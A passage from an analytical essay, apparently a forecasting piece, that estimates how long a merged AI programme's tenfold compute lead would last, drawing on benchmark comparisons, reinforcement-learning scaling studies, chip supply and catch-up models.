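| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 5.7 times |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% | 2.7 times |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 2.2 times |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 1.6 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 1.4 times |
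| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given | 1.3 times |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 1.3 times |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, gaining a lot in mathematics and factual knowledge but not much in coding. It also made up fewer answers on SimpleQA, where its rate of false answers was 37.1 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o. Someone who cared mainly about software would have seen only a small improvement, at a much higher price.

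Whether these gains were as large as expected depends on how much compute it took to train GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. GPT-4o was probably four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. If it still took as much compute to train as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 was a tenfold jump from it, and the published trend of about 12 points on GPQA per tenfold increase predicts a gain of 12 points. If it took an eighth as much as GPT-4, the jump was eightyfold and the trend predicts 23 points. The actual gain was 18 points, which is roughly in line with the trend, though part of that trend comes from better methods.

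*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* makes a more careful comparison, using eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of each other. Because the release dates are so close, most of the difference between the models should come from compute. The paper fits a line through their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 scores on or above the line. A second calculation, which starts from GPT-4 and adds 4x a year for better methods, gives much the same result.

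So the extra compute seems to have done about what the scaling trend predicted. The evidence is decent but not strong, because the trend comes from one company's models and was tested on another company's model, which had its own data and training recipe. OpenAI also credits GPT-4.5's gains to "architecture and optimization innovations" along with compute and data, and says it developed new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones.

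Even if GPT-4.5 was on trend, it disappointed people, mostly because they were comparing it with models newer than GPT-4. In the two years between the two releases, OpenAI had put out GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, so users had already received most of the improvement gradually. Developers had also learned to get more from smaller models with better data and better post-training (the further training a model gets after pretraining). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic had already released. If he is right, ten times GPT-4's compute gave OpenAI no lead in coding, the field customers were paying most attention to.

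This tenfold jump also took OpenAI 23 months, longer than the 18 that the trend of 4.5x a year would suggest. Berg and Ho note that the run needed more time and far more human effort than expected, perhaps partly because of the trial runs needed for such a scale-up. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company couldn't have trained the model with exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the run had to span several. A merged programme would face the same kind of problem at a larger scale.

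OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. About six weeks after the release, it announced that it would withdraw the model.

### GPT-5 did better with less

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that it scored 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.0 for GPT-4.5. The odds of fixing a bug rose almost fivefold, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept making each generation about a hundred times larger.

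Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in how developers divided compute between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason with reinforcement learning, which let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of ordinary post-training gives about the same result as $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of reasoning post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

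At face value, one change in method helped about as much as a tenfold jump in pretraining compute. OpenAI could have had both gains by giving GPT-4.5 the new post-training, but Epoch AI thinks it had neither the time nor the compute. Reinforcement learning runs the model over and over on practice tasks, which takes more time and compute with a big model, and the experiments needed to get it right multiply the compute required. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

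GPT-4.5's performance may understate the benefit of its larger pretraining run. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the possibility that GPT-4.5, perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold gain in effective compute, looked weak because OpenAI hadn't done the reinforcement learning well. Outsiders can't confirm this, but if it is true, GPT-4.5 tested ten times the pretraining without matching improvements in the later stages of training. A merged programme that enlarged only the pretraining run would risk the same result.

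Counting progress in years of compute growth also gives an implausible result for the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI points out that most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If the baseline is the compute of the best model at each date, then growth was under 1.6x a year, and a tenfold jump would have been equal to more than five years of progress. But capability was improving quickly by other routes, and the largest runs weren't producing the best models. Llama 4 Behemoth, an especially large model from Meta, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors.

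Epoch AI expected the detour to be short, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public compute figure to check the prediction against. At about that time, Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list of known training runs. The most recent models therefore can't yet be used to test the effect of a larger pretraining run, even if people credit one for their abilities.

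### Grok 3 to Grok 4

xAI is the other developer that has leaned heavily on scale. It hasn't published a count of operations for Grok 2 or Grok 3, so the size of that jump depends on outsiders' guesses. Berg and Ho's figure of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which came out in the same month as GPT-4.5, would make it about 19 times GPT-4 and perhaps twice GPT-4.5. The gap with GPT-4.5 is small enough to come from errors in the estimates.

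Grok 4 followed in July 2025. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that the company had spent as much compute on the model's reinforcement learning as on its pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the increase between two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which was more than tenfold.

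Epoch AI's independent estimate of Grok 4's total training compute is only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter more than Grok 3's. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's chart, because the total should be about 8 × 10^26 if Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3 and an equal amount of reinforcement learning. The chart may have measured chip time instead of operations. Chips do fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning, and if they did a quarter as many as in pretraining, the total would be 5 × 10^26. Alternatively, Grok 4 may have had less pretraining than Grok 3, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

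xAI multiplied the compute for one stage of training by ten or more, while total training compute rose by a factor of 1.25 to 2. We can learn little from this about how much progress a tenfold increase in total compute would bring, though it helps explain why progress in 2025 was so fast.

### Why tenfold jumps in reinforcement learning were cheap

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are the clearest example. At o3's launch, OpenAI showed a graph of scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, against training compute, but the labels didn't specify the kind of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it must have been compute for reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph used about a ten-thousandth as much as o3 and still scored around 25 per cent. A model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could hardly do competition mathematics. On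 this reading, o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, and OpenAI released it about four months after o1.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amounts, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, gives some idea. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20 per cent of its pretraining compute, and cost about $1 million. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for a sister model, R1-Zero, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning under 0.01 per cent, though both also got some of their skill from examples that other reasoning models had written.

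When a stage of training is that small, multiplying it by ten barely increases total training compute. The table assumes that pretraining stays the same size. Its last column shows how long a developer would take to reach the new total if its training compute grew 4x a year.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Rise in total training compute | Time at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | under a month |
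| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times | 19 months |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute doubles total training compute. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs nearly as much as a tenfold increase in all training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably had about one cheap tenfold increase left.

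### What ten times the reinforcement learning buys

Ord based his estimate of the returns on OpenAI's graphs. On the o1 graph, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer each question raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the training line was about half as steep. On the o3 graph, which used another version of the same competition, the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase in training, a similar slope to the o1 training line.

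Ord then found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens per answer to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA. The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because he has no independent figure for how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. He infers a further tenfold increase partly because the gap is the size a tenfold increase would produce.

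The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check, since the gap between o1 and GPT-5 is about what one tenfold increase in training compute should add. If Ord is right that two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute separate the models, each added about half that much. Ord's own estimate is a third. Both figures overstate the effect of the increases, because OpenAI was also improving its data and methods during that year. Epoch AI similarly says that new methods and data, rather than added compute, may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

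Controlled experiments avoid this problem, at the cost of using much smaller models. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the model's score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for that training, and A is the upper limit that the score approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For their recipe, B was about 2.

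With that value, how much a run gains from ten times the compute depends almost entirely on where it starts. A run that begins at a third of C_mid has made 9 per cent of its possible gain. Ten times the compute takes it to 91 per cent, and ten times more takes it to 99.9. This variation is one reason to distrust any average.

The ceiling can move, however. Doing the arithmetic in the last layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have given the original recipe. A larger pretrained model also raises the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

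They also tested the curve's forecasts. They fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. On the bigger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and predicted the score at 45,000. These results are impressive for reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for being erratic, but the forecasts reached only two to three times the compute used for fitting, and a tenfold jump would go much further past the data.

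In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to keep compute low enough to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, in 36 combinations. Except where scores were near their maximum, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, and that number was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with a lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

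If this holds for frontier models, it is directly relevant to GPT-4.5. Part of the value of a bigger pretraining run appears only after reinforcement learning, so a developer that does too little reinforcement learning will underestimate the value of the bigger run.

It also suggests how a merged programme should divide a tenfold step between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' extrapolation, the best share for reinforcement learning was about 20 to 28 per cent and grew with the budget. Ord reckons that a million times the reinforcement learning is worth about a hundred times the pretraining, so a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. If the gains add up, the best share for reinforcement learning is 25 per cent. I wouldn't make much of the match, since one estimate comes from chess puzzles and the other from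 unlabelled graphs.

If a programme started from a run like Grok 4, with compute split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and increased the total tenfold, it could put all the extra compute into reinforcement learning. By Ord's rates, that would be equivalent to about 0.4 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Splitting the new total three to one in favour of pretraining would be equivalent to about 1.4 tenfold increases.

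In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics. On many other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. A straight line and an S-curve could each describe the gains from compute, but how well the fitted curves forecast later performance varied with the training mixture and the subject. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning could therefore put a programme well ahead in the subjects it trained on, with no predictable gain in others. Gains from pretraining on general text seem more even, although GPT-4.5's results show that they aren't uniform.

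### Did reinforcement learning push the trend forward only once?

METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over the longer record. Some people who follow the measure argue that this speedup is a temporary effect of reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. The horizon should then return to its old growth rate from a higher starting point, for a one-time gain of less than a year.

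At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows as much in one month as it would have in one and a half months on the older trend, so it gains half a month for every month the burst lasts. If the burst began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 and ended with Grok 4 in July 2025, the total gain is five months.

The evidence since then suggests the burst lasted longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Mythos had one of about 16 hours by May 2026, or 1.7 doublings in six months. The intervals on both numbers are wide, but there's no sign of a return to the older pace. A burst of 20 months, from September 2024 to May 2026, would put the horizon ten months ahead of the older trend. But the 131-day average doubling time includes a slower period before reasoning models existed. If the true doubling time during the burst was closer to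 three months, the horizon is already nearly two years ahead.

I think the mechanism is right but the "less than a year" estimate is shaky. Either developers had more cheap scaling left than Ord thought, or better methods and larger pretraining runs took over as it ran out. Telling these explanations apart would require compute figures that developers have stopped publishing. The difference matters because the lead stays shorter for as long as the burst lasts.

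### Running a model for longer

A company without the biggest model can instead run a smaller one for longer on each question. The smaller model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and choose among them. This uses more compute every time someone asks a question, but no extra compute in training.

Cheng and colleagues' results show how close the two kinds of compute are. After reinforcement learning, their models usually did better in mathematics on a single attempt, but the original models often solved more problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning therefore works partly by helping a model find on its first try an answer it could already have found eventually. It can also improve results over many attempts. On one planning puzzle where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised its success rate over 1,024 attempts from 34 to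 51 per cent.

Several people have published exchange rates between training and running compute.

| Increase in training | Running compute per question with the same effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the reinforcement learning | about 3 times | Ord, from OpenAI's graphs |
| 10 times the pretraining | about 32 times | Ord, from two earlier estimates that 100 times the training matches 1,000 times the running |
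| 10 times the total training | about 10 times | Epoch AI, for writing training text |

The rates for pretraining differ by a factor of three, and all are rough and have limits. Ord finds that using 100 times more compute to run a model commonly raises its score from about 20 to 80 per cent on reasoning-heavy tests, but some models level off well below 80, and a model that has never learned a fact won't find it by thinking for longer.

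This trade explains much of the disagreement about what reinforcement learning is worth. Epoch AI's claim that it replaced ten times the pretraining is based on the whole improvement from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord has calculated that most of that improvement came from the much longer answers, about 30 times longer in his example, that reinforcement learning made useful. The developer saves on training but pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model. Both accounts can be right, because Epoch AI compares the cost of training to reach the same score, while Ord also counts the cost of running the model.

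By using more compute to run their models, the separate companies could match the programme's model before they could train one like it, but only on a small number of questions. Suppose the programme's run costs $5 billion and the companies' runs cost $500 million each, which is about what Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 cost. With ten times the training compute, the best model is about three times bigger, so each token costs about three times as much to produce. The smaller model must write 10 to 32 times as many tokens to do as well.

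Let S be the amount a company would spend running the smaller model, with short answers, over its lifetime. Running the bigger model costs 3 × S, plus an extra $4.5 billion for training. Getting the same quality from the smaller one costs between 10 × S and 32 × S. The bigger model is cheaper overall once S exceeds about $640 million at the lower exchange rate, or $155 million at the higher one. Large developers spend far more than that on serving customers, so for everyday use they would rather train the bigger model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* predicts that developers will return to larger pretraining runs for this reason.

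Paying 32 times as much for an answer can be worthwhile for a few very valuable questions. A company that wants the best possible answer to a research problem can easily afford it. The programme can do the same with its own model, so it stays ahead wherever both sides spend equally. But a lead of eight or ten months on ordinary questions could disappear on questions where its competitors are willing to spend much more.

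## Following the lead after the merger

The leads calculated so far are for the day the merged programme finishes its big run. But the programme would need time to prepare that run, and the gap could widen or narrow afterwards as both sides keep building. Most of the calculations below measure the lead in years of compute growth and assume that the separate companies' largest run grows 4.5x a year, so a tenfold jump is initially worth 18 months.

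### What a delay costs

Each month the programme spends preparing without adding chips shortens its lead by a month. Suppose the companies merge today and the programme could, in theory, train a model with ten times the compute of anyone's largest run. If it spends nine months preparing with the same stock of chips, the baseline's largest run grows 3.1 times in the meantime, and the programme's run is only 3.2 times as large when it finishes. At the baseline's growth rate of 4.5x a year, that is a lead of 9.4 months.

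If the programme instead adds chips at the baseline's rate while it prepares, its run still uses ten times the baseline's compute on the later date. The lead is still 18 months but starts nine months late. A programme that grew 2.5x a year while preparing would have a lead of about 15 months.

Better algorithms make the lead shorter, but then each month of delay also costs less, as long as the programme trains with the newest methods when it finally starts. If d is the delay in years and the programme's compute stands still, the lead is

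L = log(10 / g^d) / log(g × a)

| Delay with no new chips | Size of the programme's run compared with the baseline's | Lead in compute growth | Lead if methods improve 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 6.1 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 3.7 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 3.2 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2.2 times | 6 months | 4 months |

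If the delay also froze the programme's methods, each month of delay would reduce the figure in the last column by a month, leaving less than two months after a nine-month delay.

Only the extra delay counts, because the separate companies also need test runs and months of training for each new model. The best guide to its length is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost at once, but buying several hundred million dollars' worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion project needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and a $300 billion one may need a new chip factory, which takes four to five. The estimate is loose, since later in the same essay Epoch gives eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible.

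Much of that time goes on construction, which a merger can skip because the chips are already running, unless the programme wants one purpose-built site. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, but Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes around two years. Two years without new chips would use up the whole 18 months.

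Even with existing chips, the programme would have to make different kinds of hardware work together. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which probably accounted for about half of its capacity at the end of 2025. Developers usually have to rewrite much of their training software for it to run well on another kind of chip. The programme could avoid most of this work by using only the chips of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI for the run. But those three together had only 1.9 times OpenAI's compute, so a tenfold step would take about half of their research and development compute, compared with about 29 per cent if the programme could use all five labs' chips.

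The labs also don't own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A merged lab would therefore inherit mostly leases. But control of chips can shift quickly if someone pays enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year.

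A delay of four to eight months seems a reasonable guess for a programme that uses existing chips, given how much new software and how many trial runs OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5. The labs would keep receiving new hardware under their contracts during that time. If that hardware increased their compute 2.5x a year, the delay would shorten the lead by only one and a half to three months.

### Three ways the gap could develop

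Once the big run is finished, the lead depends on how fast each side grows. If the programme's largest run grows by a factor of p each year and the baseline's by g, the programme's run after t years is larger than the baseline's by a factor of

10 × (p / g)^t

The lead at any date is the time the baseline needs to close that gap. The table shows the gap along three paths. Each cell gives the lead in months, with the size of the gap in brackets.

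| Years after the run | Both sides grow 4.5x a year | Programme grows 2.5x, companies 4.5x | Programme grows 2.5x, companies 4.5x for two years and then 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months (10 times) | 18 months (10 times) | 18 months (10 times) |
| 1 | 18 months (10 times) | 14 months (5.6 times) | 15 months (5.6 times) |
| 2 | 18 months (10 times) | 9 months (3.1 times) | 15 months (3.1 times) |
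| 3 | 18 months (10 times) | 4 months (1.7 times) | 15 months (3.1 times) |
| 4 | 18 months (10 times) | none | 15 months (3.1 times) |

If the programme matches the baseline's growth, it stays 18 months ahead indefinitely. The usual answer, which treats the lead as a fixed number of months, depends on the assumption that growth does match.

If the programme grows only 2.5x a year, roughly the pace at which chip sales have been growing, it loses about 4.7 months of lead every year. After 3.9 years the separate companies would have caught up, and from then on the largest run would be smaller than if they had never merged.

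In the last column, the companies also slow down, two years after the programme does, and part of the lead is permanent. The lead in months shrinks less than the compute gap, because the companies take longer to close a gap of any given size when they grow more slowly. During the second year, the lead falls by a fifth, while the gap shrinks from tenfold to threefold. At 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute, the programme's model would go from 9 points ahead to a little over 4.

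### Growth borrowed from later years

The programme's compute would probably grow more slowly than that of the separate companies, which have been increasing their share of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of operating chips at the end of 2025. If its compute grew 4x a year and the world's stock 2.5x, its share would grow 1.6x a year and reach 100 per cent in almost five years.

A merger of the five labs would start with a share of about 38 per cent. It would immediately have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, a gain that OpenAI would have taken about 2.7 years to make by enlarging its own share. The merged programme's share could then rise only 2.6 times before it held all the chips, which would take about 20 months if it tried to keep growing 4.5x a year. Some of the merger's gain is therefore growth that the largest lab would have had anyway, only sooner.

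The rest of the tenfold step comes from giving the final run a larger share of the programme's compute, and the separate companies could have done that too. In 2025, Epoch AI expected them to keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one to two years by using more of their chips for training, even if their total number of chips grew more slowly.

The programme could escape the limit only if the world made chips faster. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a new one four to five, so even with heavy government spending, most of the extra supply would arrive after the lead had started to shrink. Epoch AI accepts that political will might shorten construction times. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027. With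 chips improving 1.35x a year, the total computing power produced would grow about 1.7x a year. The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimates were 20 million sold and 16 million running.

How much of the lead survives depends mostly on how soon the separate companies would have slowed their expansion. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they would slow soon, because investors would want to see returns from each expansion before paying for the next, and each expansion would take longer than the last. On this view, a developer's first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

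Spending growth has sped up since then. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2x a year in dollar terms when Epoch made that argument. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

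There are still signs of a gradual slowdown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, compared with 3x before. Chips that do 40 per cent more work per watt each year would turn that into about 3.5x annual growth in compute. Spending growth at the biggest cloud companies also seems likely to slow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. If it only just passes $1 trillion, that would be growth of about a third, down from about 70 per cent a year.

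The baseline therefore probably grows 3.5x to 4x a year until about 2028, after which its growth slows towards the pace of chip production. This is close to the last column of the table. If the companies grew 4x a year for two years and 2.5x after that, while the programme grew 2.5x throughout, the lead would start at 20 months and settle at about 18, although the programme's run would fall from ten times the baseline's compute to about four times.

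A later merger would have less room to grow. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, Google's AGI effort 16 per cent, xAI 12 per cent and Meta's AGI effort 6 per cent. A merger of just those four would start with 54 per cent, so it could not double its share.

The gain from pooling compute would shrink even if the programme ended up with every chip. Suppose the two leading companies would eventually have held 40 per cent of the world's compute each, as in Epoch AI's example. A programme with all the chips would then have 2.5 times as much compute as either company would have had. If compute grows 2.5x a year, that equals a 12-month lead, which the programme could extend only by using a larger share of its compute for the final training run.

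### The lead over rivals

People who want a merger for strategic reasons usually care more about the programme's lead over outside developers, especially those in China, than about its lead over the baseline. The two leads can develop very differently, because only real rivals can learn from the programme's model.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models on its index by about four months, with an average gap of 8 points. In cybersecurity they trail by six to seven months, and the best open model is from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If a tenfold step added 9 points to the lead, the gap on the index would roughly double as soon as the programme finished its training run.

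Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how copying closes such a gap. Gan, an economist, is studying how long a country could safely pause AI development. In the model, a follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress each month = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

The second term is copying, which closes 10.6 per cent of the gap every month. Copying is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped, because near the end it has only its own research to rely on. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

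(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying provides 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is about 4, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

These numbers describe a scenario, as Gan says. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan works backwards from them to find that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In the simplified version, an original lead of four months would require 94 per cent, and one of eight months 58 per cent. The scenario also assumes that AI systems already do much of the research, and nobody has measured the rate of copying under those conditions.

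The same equations suggest that any extra lead a merger gave a programme over its rivals wouldn't last long. If both sides keep advancing at steady speeds after the jump, the extra lead shrinks at 10.6 per cent a month, so half of it is gone after six and a half months and about 72 per cent after a year. The rivals don't overtake the programme, because it keeps advancing too, but they return to about their old distance behind it. They would then be more capable than without the merger, because they would have had a better model to learn from.

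This probably overstates how fast a lead built on compute would fade. A rival can learn methods from research papers, former employees or a model's answers, but it can't get ten times the chips that way. A programme that kept its model private would give rivals even less to learn from. But if someone stole the model's parameters, the programme would immediately lose its lead over the thief. Forethought thinks a single project's parameters would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and doesn't know which effect would be larger.

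Forethought warns that a Western merger might also prompt a Chinese one, and that China might merge its efforts more quickly and efficiently. According to Dean, Chinese AGI projects could go from 2 per cent of the world's compute to 12 per cent by the end of 2027, mostly by pooling existing chips in one national effort. On a logarithmic scale, that sixfold rise would cancel nearly 80 per cent of a tenfold jump. But only the part of the rise caused by the Western merger would count against the merger, and in Dean's scenario China merges its projects whether or not the West does.

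More compute also lets a rival catch up much faster. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would need only 4.4 months to catch a leader that had stopped, even without copying anything. In the same scenario, a lead can shrink while nobody is visibly advancing. If both countries pause and one later restarts in secret, the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because its stock of chips has kept growing.

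That matters because some people want a bigger lead so that they can slow down later, when AI becomes more dangerous. Forethought describes this as a possible benefit of speeding up American development, but adds that a country that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, however large its lead.

### Whether a merged project would be slower

All these cases assume that the programme uses its compute as well as the separate companies would have. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, and leaves open whether the gain from pooled compute would outweigh these drawbacks.

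Some critics argue that a merger would more likely slow progress than speed it up. They reason that a developer's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to drop and how to track down a fault in a training run, so two organisations with the same chips can progress at very different speeds. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, and customers and investors move towards it. A merger replaces them with one management that has no competitors and is unlikely to be as good as the best of those it replaced. The critics also point out that private companies already have strong commercial reasons to build advanced AI and can raise enormous sums for it, so a government would add less than it did to the Manhattan Project.

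Evidence from the past two years partly supports them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet its models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding for much of that period. Meta used about a million H100-equivalents at the end of the year and was still trying to catch up with the leaders. The comparisons are imperfect because the companies had different goals and customers, but they show that twice the compute doesn't guarantee a better model.

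A merged project might be no slower. It could use the best methods of all five companies from the first day, and its researchers could stop repeating one another's experiments. Forethought suggests it could also keep some competition, because teams inside the project might still race each other and many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought considers this weaker than real competition because it would depend on policies the government could change at any time, rather than on the risk that a company that falls behind will fail.

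How badly the programme would have to be managed to lose its lead depends on whether it wastes compute once or slows research every year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a tenfold step is worth 10.6 months. If the programme wasted half its compute, it would get a fivefold step and still lead by 7.4 months. It would have to waste nine-tenths of its compute to lose the lead at once.

Slower research does less damage at first, but the damage accumulates. If the programme's methods improved 2x a year while the separate companies' improved 3x, it would lose about two months of lead every year, even if its compute kept pace with theirs. If its compute also grew 2.5x a year against their 4.5x, the lead would be gone after 28 months, instead of the 47 it would last if its methods kept pace. Only faster research inside the programme, perhaps from the extra compute for experiments, could offset the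 loss.

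## Testing whether the step speeds up research for good

Most estimates of the lead so far assume that methods improve on a fixed schedule, whoever owns the chips. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a merged programme would have more compute to run them on. If that permanently sped up the yearly improvement in its methods, its lead would keep growing instead of staying at a fixed number of months.

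### One jump in research compute

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published what became the standard model of how research effort turns into progress. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the accumulated gain from better methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when E rises by 1 per cent. It is probably below 1, because experiments run at the same time partly duplicate one another. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, each further percentage gain in A takes more research than the last.

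Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows by a factor of g every year. The growth rate of A rises as long as E^λ grows faster than A^β. Once the two grow equally fast, A grows steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of E, with both rates measured in logarithms.

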